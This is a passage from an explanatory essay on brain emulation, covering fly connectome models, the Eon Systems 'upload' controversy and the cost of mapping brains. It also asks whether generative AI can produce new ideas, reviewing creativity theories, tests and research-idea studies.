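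number of synapses between them × 0.275 millivolts,

upwards or downwards depending on which chemical the first neuron probably releases. The 0.275 is the only number the team tuned. The other values came from the map or from earlier studies.

In all 100 runs, switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. After the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in 1 run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

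They then tested the model on living flies. They took 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region, switched each on with light and watched whether the mouthparts moved:

| | Mouthparts moved | They didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no movement" would have achieved most of that accuracy, with 92 types right, or 87%, but it would have missed all 14 types that do move the mouthparts. The model found 10 of those 14, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment.

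The model also correctly predicted some surprising results. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding, and in living flies they did. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, the model predicted that only one of two groups of touch neurons would strongly activate a particular cell, even though both connect directly to it, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Recordings confirmed this.

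The fly model's mistakes also make sense. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so switching on a neuron that only inhibits others has no effect, whereas in a real fly it can release a third neuron from inhibition. The model also failed on a neuron that seems to work through neuropeptides. It can't learn, and it doesn't simulate hunger. Even the strongest sugar signal activates only 455 of its neurons.

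Shiu's model is the best evidence so far in favor of copying brains. Without any training, it predicted how several circuits respond using only a wiring map and a very crude model of a neuron. But these successes involve short paths between a sense and a muscle, in an animal whose wiring is largely innate. Mineault points out that the function of a mammal's cortex depends much more on learning.

### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

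In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards some banana, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal". Shiu was by then the company's head of engineering.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains what the company built. It connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints that other researchers had made from an X-ray scan of a fly. The system repeats four steps:

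1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg or dust on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions to walk, turn, groom or eat.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

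A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Eon's engineers set by hand how much each one they used should affect, say, turning speed. The leg movements came from existing controllers that had learned to imitate real flies. The video showed a separate model of the fly's visual system, but Eon Systems admits this was "somewhat decorative" and had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

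Neuroscientists objected that the brain model was only choosing from a short list of behaviours. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that you could replace the connectome with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and get much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation wants brain emulation to succeed, but its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body programmed to keep its balance can make even random signals look like behaviour. The foundation wants to see whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's.

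The neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton supported this objection with an experiment. Her team connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly's body through a network trained by reinforcement learning, and the fly walked. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had also used reinforcement learning, but Eon's own post describes controllers trained by imitation and connections chosen by hand. Brunton's experiment may therefore not reproduce Eon's method, but it does show that a virtual fly's ability to walk isn't evidence that it has a fly's brain.

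Andregg's claim of "91% behavior accuracy" probably comes from Shiu's 2024 paper, and if so, it is also misleading. In that paper, 91% is the share of predictions that a brain model with no body got right. Most of the predictions were about whether one motor neuron would fire, so the figure doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

Eon's defenders have two replies, the first of which concerns the word "upload". Andregg told The Verge that uploading isn't all or nothing and has different levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* answers that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before Eon did anything. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The technical post also warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can produce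 all of a fly's behaviour.

Andregg's second, more substantial reply is that it's remarkable that a list of connections, their approximate strengths and a very simple model of a neuron produced anything recognisable. He's right, because such a crude model could easily have produced noise. But the evidence for this comes from Shiu's original experiments, especially the one with shuffled connections. Eon could test its own fly by shuffling the wiring and seeing whether the fly still ate and groomed at the right moments. Srinivas Turaga, who works on connectome models at Janelia, told The Transmitter that Eon had published too little for anyone to know whether its brain model does better than a random network.

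Newer maps remove one of the obstacles. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes a 2026 connectome that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that another, of a male fly, has more than 166,000 neurons. Programmers soon used the male fly's connectome to play video games. Mineault looked at the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations don't use the fly's own wiring all the way from the senses to the muscles. The one that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, was trained on a single song and made little use of visual input.

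Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used a fly's connectome as the controller for a virtual body and trained it by reinforcement learning until it moved stably. A worm's connectome can also learn to move a fly, so to show that the fly's own wiring matters, it would have to learn faster or move the body better than other networks of the same size.

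### Mapping a mouse, then a person

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in this detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The next projects aim for about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of the brain.

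In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. Schons reports that, by this estimate, 20 electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, producing 500 petabytes of images. The imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years.

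Wellcome's range comes to between $100 and $300 per neuron for a mouse's 70 million neurons. Schons elsewhere puts the current cost of proofreading at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion in total. On either figure, a mouse map is affordable only if software takes over most of the proofreading. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reportedly cuts the human work about 80-fold, which would lower Wellcome's estimate to between $90 million and $260 million.

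Two other techniques may help. Researchers can soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to 20 times its original size, so an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. The research organisation E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart. Schons now thinks a complete mouse brain map could take about five years and $100 million, although later in the same essay he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. Either cost would be far below Wellcome's estimate, but nobody has yet used these methods on a whole mouse brain.

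The human map is at a much earlier stage. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of a woman's temporal cortex, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. They identified about 16,000 neurons and had fully proofread 104. A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging all of it in the same way would produce

1.4 petabytes × 1.2 million ≈ 1.7 million petabytes,

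or 1.7 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The best compression methods shrink such data up to 128-fold, which would still leave tens of thousands of petabytes at the upper estimate.

Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage, assuming that software does nearly all the proofreading. His optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s. That is less than the current price of the map it needs, so he must expect that price to fall a lot. He allows that the cost could be ten times higher and that a human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. Many AI forecasters now expect human-level AI by other means about 20 years before even his optimistic date.

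### Simulations as big as a brain

Researchers can simulate a brain-sized network without first mapping a brain, by estimating the wiring from available data or generating it from statistical rules. These simulations partly test whether size and processing power are enough without the detailed wiring.

Three recent ones are very large:

| Simulation | Neurons | Connections | Where the wiring came from |
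|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | About 5×10^13 | A brain scan of one of the researchers |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | About 10 million | 2.6×10^10 | Databases of mouse cells and pathways |
| Jülich network for JUPITER, 2025 | 20 billion | 10^14 | Statistical rules |

The Fudan team simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, using a supercomputer with about 14,000 GPUs. The scan used to wire the model was far too coarse to show single neurons, so the team had to guess the individual connections. The model had an average of 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number by Schons's estimate. Simulating about five minutes of brain activity took around ten hours, 120 times as long as in a real brain.

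The Fugaku simulation, by Japanese researchers and the Allen Institute in Seattle, has far fewer neurons but models each one in more detail, as a branching cell with currents flowing through its parts. It took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The Jülich project, at a research centre in Germany, uses simple neurons instead. It developed a way to build and run a network roughly the size of a human cerebral cortex on JUPITER, Europe's largest supercomputer.

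The Fugaku and Jülich teams wanted to know whether their software could handle networks of that size and how fast it would run. Neither team tested whether its network could remember, recognise or work out anything, so their results can't show that brain-sized computing fails to produce thinking. They do show that a network doesn't start to think just because it has as many neurons as a cortex, but Moravec and Kurzweil expected such a network to need the right program too, which here would mean the right wiring and learning rules.

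If simple model neurons are good enough, computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that simulating a mouse brain with such neurons takes about 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single modern GPU can supply. The simulation also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the GPU has 0.288 terabytes, so holding the model would take four to seven GPUs. Schons assumes that the simulation needs 50 to 100 times as much processing power, and estimates 20 GPUs for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human brain. AI companies already operate larger clusters. A human brain simulation would still run slowly, because the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another.

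### A chip with nothing hidden

Even with a complete map of the brain and recordings of all its activity, researchers might not understand how it thinks. In 2017, Jonas and Kording had equivalent data for a simulated 6502 microprocessor, which has only 3,510 transistors, but their analyses did not adequately explain how it works.

They had the chip run three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. One test copied a standard method in neuroscience, damaging part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. They disabled the transistors one at a time. This made no difference for 1,565 of them, and for another 1,560 it kept all three games from starting. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games.

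The chip has no transistors specialised for Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist might conclude that some of those 385 are. The transistors do general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happens to depend on a particular transistor when another doesn't. Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the image on the screen. Some transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, as neurons in the visual system do, even though their function wasn't directly related to brightness.

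Brains aren't designed like chips, and some of these methods may work better on brains. Still, the result should worry anyone who hopes to work out the brain's methods from a connectome and build them into AI. Jonas and Kording had no way to infer what the chip was calculating from the activity of its parts, and more data would not have given them one.

Not knowing what each part does is less of a problem for people who only want to copy a brain. Enthusiasts simulated the 6502 chip by photographing a real one under a microscope, tracing its wiring and combining that map with a rule for how a transistor switches. The simulation runs the original games, and they could have built it without knowing what most of the transistors were for. Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but they still don't have an equally reliable rule for how its neurons behave.

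## Whether generative AI can have new ideas, in theory and in controlled tests

If generative AI can have new ideas, at least that part of human thinking doesn't require copying a brain.

### What counts as a new idea

Psychologists usually define a creative product as both original and effective. This excludes a random string of letters, which has no use, and an exact copy of a good bridge, which isn't original. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* finds this definition ambiguous, although most researchers accept it. The definition doesn't specify to whom the product must be new.

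In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from historically new ideas, which nobody had before. Suppose a child notices that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and guesses that continuing this way always gives a square number. The guess is impressive and new to the child, but it isn't historically new, because the ancient Greeks already knew the pattern.

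Boden also described three ways of arriving at a new idea:

- **Combining** familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. For example, physicists once pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
- **Exploring** what the rules of a style or theory allow. A composer who writes a new fugue in the style of Bach does this.
- **Transforming** the rules, so that people can think things they couldn't think before. Euclid's geometry allows exactly one parallel to a line through a given point. In the nineteenth century mathematicians dropped that rule and obtained new geometries, which physicists later used to describe gravity.

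People who say that AI can only combine ideas usually mean that it can't transform the rules. The boundary between transforming rules and working within them is blurry, because someone who drops one of Euclid's rules keeps the others and is also exploring the possible sets of rules. Combinations of existing ideas can also be important.

Some theorists say creativity also requires the creator to intend the result, or to have emotions and a point of view. Charles Goodyear is said to have discovered how to make rubber durable by accidentally heating a mixture on a stove. On a strict reading of the intention requirement, his discovery wasn't creative, even though it was new and it worked. These requirements affect how much credit a machine deserves, but not whether it has produced an idea that nobody had before.

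### Learning from old text

*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) cites critics who think generative AI is limited to "incremental creativity" because it relies on existing data. The simplest form of this argument is that a system trained to predict existing text can only reproduce that text.

Taken literally, this is false. As *On the Creativity of AI Agents* explains, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If only two continuations are plausible at each step, the number of possible passages of 100 tokens is

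2^100 ≈ 10^30,

or about 10^17 times the number of tokens in Llama 3.1's training data. Nearly all of those passages are new. But new wording can express an old idea, so this doesn't get us very far.

A better reply is that the people who wrote the training text had new ideas themselves. During training, a model might read the first half of a paper and have to predict the second half, in which the author solves a problem. Being able to solve the problem would help the model much more than knowing which words are common, and training strengthens whatever improves the predictions. A model that learned some general method of solving problems this way could apply it to an unsolved problem.

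This shows that learning from old text doesn't rule out new ideas, but it doesn't show that models learn such methods. Authors rarely publish their false starts, so a model might learn how people write about discoveries without learning how they make them. It might also learn to give the most typical continuation, which is seldom original.

The argument also describes only part of how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward for a correct answer whether or not anyone has written it down. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to rearrange, and found sequences of moves that were new to professionals, who later studied them.

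*Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?* (2024) proposes a statistical test in place of the question of whether AI is "really" creative. Roughly, a model passes if a judge can't tell its work from that of human creators in at least a chosen share of cases, say 90%. Learning from data doesn't rule this out. However, a model could pass by matching ordinary writers and artists, most of whom never have an important idea that no one has had before.

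### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, claims to have calculated a limit on the creativity of large language models. In the University of South Australia's announcement of his paper (2025), he says that skilled people occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that a large language model "never will". He thinks AI would need a new architecture to do so, one whose ideas aren't tied to past statistical patterns.

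Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes the calculation. Cropley starts from the standard definition and multiplies effectiveness (E) by novelty (N), each on a scale from 0 to 1. He then considers how a language model might finish the sentence "The cat sat on the …". The word "mat" is very probable, so it fits well but surprises nobody. "Red wrench" is surprising but makes no sense. Cropley concludes that a model's novelty falls as its effectiveness rises, and approximates this as N = 1 − E. Creativity is then

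E × N = E × (1 − E) = 0.25 − (E − 0.5)².

The squared term can't be negative, so the total can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when effectiveness and novelty are both 0.5. Cropley compares this maximum with earlier research on human creativity and places it at the boundary between amateur and professional work.

The algebra is correct, but the ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that N = 1 − E, which means that a thing becomes less new by exactly as much as it becomes more useful. Under that assumption, nothing can score high on both, whether a person or a model made it. Cropley applies the assumption only to models and allows human creators to score high on both.

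He justifies the assumption by treating a probable word as an effective one. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* opens with clocks "striking thirteen". Suppose a reader in 1949 would have given "thirteen" a 1% chance. Cropley's formula then gives it

0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01,

although it was exactly the right word for Orwell's purpose. The formula fails here because it measures how expected the word was and calls that its usefulness.

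The formula also measures how unexpected an answer is to the model, not whether people already know it. If a model is asked to multiply two random ten-digit numbers, it may be almost certain of the next digit once it has worked out the product, so the formula gives the answer a novelty near zero, even though quite possibly nobody has ever written that product down. The same problem would arise with an important new result, because a model that had just worked it out would also be nearly certain how to finish the sentence stating it.

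The formula also gives strange results for anything longer than a word. If each word in a 100-word answer has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of

0.5^100 ≈ 8×10^-31.

If the whole text were treated as one product, it would have almost no effectiveness, and therefore almost no creativity, even if it was brilliant. Averaging the scores of the separate words avoids this problem, but the average wouldn't show whether the words form a good idea together.

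Dolan notes that the analysis assumes simple ways of picking the next word and leaves out people who edit or select the results. Selection can be powerful. Suppose a model finds a good solution only once in 1,000 attempts. In 5,000 independent attempts it has a

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

chance of finding it at least once, and if a computer can check the attempts, nobody needs the good one to be probable.

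Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* collected reactions to the paper, mostly from people in business. Iliya Rybchin, an AI consultant, argued that people also create by recombining what they have seen, read and tasted. Alesha Brown, who runs a publishing company, thinks AI lacks the experience and willingness to take risks behind human work, but she calls this an argument about agency and depth rather than a mathematical proof. That seems right. Cropley may have identified a real tendency in language models to produce the expected, but he hasn't shown that they can't go beyond it.

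### How image models make pictures they have never seen

A different mathematical argument seems to show that image generators called diffusion models should only be able to copy. These models make a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, developers add noise to real pictures until nothing recognisable is left, and the network learns to reverse the process. At each step, the network estimates how every pixel should change.

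For a fixed set of training pictures, the best possible estimate has an exact formula. Leaving out some scaling factors, it is

change = sum over all training pictures of wᵢ × (picture i − current image),

where wᵢ is the probability that the current image is a noisy version of picture i. As the image moves towards one training picture, that picture's weight rises and pulls the image more strongly. Eventually one picture has nearly all the weight, and the model reproduces it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality must come from the network's failure to do perfectly what it was trained to do.

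Kamb and Ganguli then worked out how it fails. Convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, have two restrictions. Each pixel's update depends only on a small patch around it, and the network applies the same rule everywhere, so away from the edges a patch's position in the picture does not affect the update. They calculated the best estimate a network could make under these restrictions. In that estimate, each patch is pulled towards the bit of a training picture it most resembles, and distant patches can be pulled towards different pictures. The finished image is a mosaic of pieces that fit their neighbours but may never have appeared together in a training picture.

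Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfectly trained model would produce only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the restricted model can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel matches the majority of its patch. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick satisfy this rule. If the edges of a 32-by-32 picture wrap round, there are about 4.9 million ways to draw such stripes, and these are only a small part of what the rule allows.

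Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and real trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They used four collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. For the version of the theory that best described each network, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can start to become a leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

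The theory works less well for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other. For one such network, the theory's median r² was 0.77, against 0.48 for the formula that only copies. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic into a recognisable object. These networks process small patches of an image, as the early visual system does, but attention didn't come from copying a brain. Both features help to produce a picture that is new and makes sense.

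Google published a related result in July 2026, which Chen (2026) explains in *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* using a one-dimensional example with two training points, at −1 and +1. A perfect model pulls everything left of zero to −1 and everything right of zero to +1. The pull changes direction abruptly at zero, and networks have trouble learning such sudden changes, partly because developers usually discourage large weights during training. A trained network learns a gentler slope instead, so points near the middle move more slowly and stop before reaching either training point.

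The mathematics is in a paper by Chen (2025), *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*. Let δ be the distance from each example within which the network still learns the correct pull. A point at position x late in the process finishes at

x ÷ (1 − δ) if it lies between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ,

and at the nearer example otherwise. If δ is 0.5, a point at 0.3 finishes at 0.6, which is new, while a point at 0.7 finishes at 1, which is a copy.

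Real pictures lie in a space with thousands of dimensions, where most points look like noise. Smoothing weakens the pull towards individual training examples much more than the pull towards the region where realistic pictures lie, so a generated picture can be new without being blurry. Chen proved this for simple cases, mainly small networks and evenly spaced examples on a straight line, and tested it on some simple curves. Tom May reported the work under the title *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?* (2026), but Chen concludes more modestly that what people call creativity in these models might be a predictable result of how networks learn.

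Mosaics are combinations in Boden's sense, and filling the gaps between examples is closest to exploring. Neither theory explains how a model could change the rules, and neither covers language models, although language models raise a similar puzzle. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) points out that generative models in general would do best at their training task by memorising the data perfectly, yet they tend to produce new examples. A system trained to reproduce its data can therefore do more than reproduce it, but people still have to test whether the new examples are any good.

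### Ten unrelated words

Many psychological tests of creativity measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied answers. In the Divergent Association Task, a person has two to four minutes to list ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible. A program measures how far apart each pair of words is in meaning, based on how people use them in a large body of text, then averages the distances. "Galaxy", "fork" and "freedom" would score higher than "cat", "dog" and "hamster".

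According to SciTechDaily's *AI Is Now More Creative Than the Average Human* (2026), Antoine Bellemare-Pépin and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models with 100,000 people on this test. Some models, including GPT-4, beat the average person. But the more creative half of the people had a higher average than any of the models, and the top 10% were further ahead. The researchers also compared haiku, film plots and short stories by models and people. The models sometimes did better than the average person, but the most skilled writers did better than the models.

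The journal *Scientific Reports* published the study in January 2026, but Bellemare-Pepin (2024) had posted an earlier version in May 2024. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

People who score well on the word test also tend to score well on other creativity tests, which is why psychologists use it. But a machine can do well for reasons unrelated to creativity. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would get a good score, because most pairs of random nouns are only loosely related. Bellemare-Pépin and colleagues also changed a model's performance by adjusting its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, or by telling it to think about the origins of words.

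Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, used a version of the test that also accounts for whether the words are appropriate. Smaller models often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel answers. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that the training that makes models more helpful also makes their answers more conventional. Cropley assumed a similar trade-off between novelty and appropriateness, but this one was measured, and it varies between models.

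Even a list of words that earned a perfect score on the word test wouldn't be a historically new idea. Someone who writes "galaxy, fork, freedom" hasn't claimed or invented anything, and the scoring program doesn't check whether anybody has written the list before. The test measures how widely a person or model can range over familiar concepts. That ability may help in finding a new combination, but the person or model still has to identify which combination is worth something.

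Other tests use more realistic tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick. PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* reports on an analysis of 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025, with human participants ranging from students to professional designers. The analysis found that AI had no overall advantage. These tests do count usefulness, but participants normally get credit for an answer that few others give, even if people have used bricks that way for centuries.

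*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) examined writing by people and by newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. Readers were significantly more likely to judge an expression creative if a person had written it. They were somewhat more likely to find rare word sequences creative, but they also found some common ones creative, and some rare ones didn't make sense in context. In text from two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, rarer wording was less likely to make sense. Counting unusual phrases is therefore a poor way to measure originality, especially in AI text.

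### Drawing from a few lines

Silvia Rondini and colleagues at the University of Barcelona ran a test with pictures instead of words. They gave artists, non-artists and image-generating AI abstract marks, such as two lines, a dot or a semicircle, and asked for a drawing based on them. In one condition the AI got only a basic instruction, and in another a person supplied an idea for the picture. Judges rated how much they liked each drawing and how vivid, original, beautiful and intriguing it was.

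Rondini told the magazine Nautilus that the artists scored highest, followed by the non-artists, and that the AI came close to the non-artists when it was given human ideas but scored far lower on its own. She concludes that these models can render an idea well but don't have an imagination of their own, and that abstract marks give them nothing meaningful to build on.

The large gap between the two AI conditions supports the first part of her conclusion. Whether the second part holds depends on which system you test. Image generators mostly learn to turn descriptions into pictures, so one that is asked to interpret a dot and two lines lacks the description it was built to work from. A language model could supply it. To find out whether AI can do without the human idea, researchers would have to add a third condition in which another model proposes what to draw.

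People who use AI for ideas may also end up with similar ones. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported that writers who could get story ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, with the largest gains among the less creative writers. But these stories were more similar to each other than stories written without AI.

### Asking experts to rate research ideas

A research proposal is much closer to a historically new idea, because it is supposed to contain something that other researchers haven't tried. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models. They also had an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a proposal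 on the same topic as each human one.

The system first looked up related papers. It then generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates, expanded the rest into proposals and picked the best in a tournament where the model judged them in pairs. Si and colleagues also prepared a third set, for which one of them chose the best AI ideas by hand.

To hide who had written what, they had a language model rewrite all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts guessing which were by AI did no better than chance. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10:

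| Average score | Experts' ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty held up under three different statistical tests. The small difference in feasibility could have been chance.

The experts probably weren't at their best. Of the 49, 37 came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so roughly in the middle. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were in the top or bottom quarter 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement on the same measure was 66% and 72% for reviews of complete papers at two AI conferences.

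Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the system generated on each topic were distinct, and new ones became rarer the longer it ran. Generating more ideas therefore soon stopped helping, at least with this model and these prompts.

### Carrying the ideas out

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to each carry out one idea from the first study. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and AI had written 24. Each researcher got an idea at random from a topic they knew, without being told where it came from. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code.

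| Average score | Experts' ideas, before | After | AI ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the experts' scores on all four measures. They ended slightly lower, but with only 43 projects that final gap could be chance. The experiment shows that reviewers had overrated the AI proposals, but not that the experts' ideas were better.

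The fall in novelty scores is odd, because the results of an experiment can't change whether someone has had the idea before. Reviewers may have noticed similarities to earlier work once they saw the details, or disappointing results may have made the project seem less original. Either way, the scores partly measure reviewers' impressions of novelty, which can be wrong.

### Looking for the original

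Reviewers in the first study spent about half an hour on each proposal and had no particular reason to suspect copying. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI documents were copied and to look for the source. The documents were 36 new proposals made with Si and colleagues' system, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers from a program called The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

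Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers to confirm each case. These researchers confirmed 12 cases, or 24%. Including cases where the researchers couldn't be reached, the total was 18, or 36%. Two of the four examples from Si and colleagues were among the confirmed cases. One of these, on measuring how uncertain a language model is, proposed building a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had used the same method and called it a weighted adjacency matrix.

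Software was poor at catching the copying. The system's own check, which searches for similar papers and uses a model to compare them, had removed only about 1% of the proposals. Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in existing papers. The same kind of check, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 51% of these. Two other tools, including the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin, caught none of the 36 they were given.

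Telling experts to look for copying may have made them see too much of it, and in four cases the researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered the score by at least two points. Gupta and Pruthi also didn't give the experts any proposals written by people. Researchers often reinvent things by accident, so we can't tell whether 24% is unusually high.

Although the experts were looking hard for sources, they rated 14 of the 50 documents as mostly new and another two as completely original, nearly a third in total. If they were right, a 2024 system was already producing some research proposals that nobody had published. New proposals aren't necessarily good, though, and nobody carried these out to check.

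The proposals in all three experiments came from models available by 2024. Today's best models can do much of the work that Si and colleagues paid people to do, so a system can try out its own ideas and discard the ones that fail. That should narrow the gap between how good an idea sounds and how well it works, but it won't necessarily make the ideas more varied. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) examines variety by comparing the whole range of AI ideas with that of human papers.

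A convincing test of a historically new idea has to show that nobody had the idea before and that it works. Expert ratings don't show either very well. Problems that many people have tried and failed to solve are a better test, particularly in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

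## Whether AI's results in mathematics and science contain new ideas

Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in 2014, said early in 2026 that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept" (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). He was replying to a high school student who hoped to become a mathematician and had asked whether AI would soon make mathematicians useless. Hairer thought the subject was fairly safe.

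Hairer had some evidence for this from First Proof, a set of questions he and several colleagues had just compiled from their own unpublished research so that no model could look up the answers. The best public models struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt at each. Hairer was impressed by how well the models combined known arguments, but their answers tended to explain the easy steps at length and the crucial one too briefly.

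People had also become wary after an embarrassing episode in October 2025, when OpenAI researchers said that a GPT model had found the solution to a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found it in the existing literature, according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*. A later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, did solve an Erdős problem "more or less autonomously", in the words of the mathematician Terence Tao, and nobody could find that solution in print. But a solution can be new without containing much of an idea, so judging the idea requires looking at the mathematics.

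### A bound that went from exponential to polynomial

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), Timothy Gowers describes giving the model some open problems about sums. Gowers is a Fields medallist who also works on getting computers to prove theorems.

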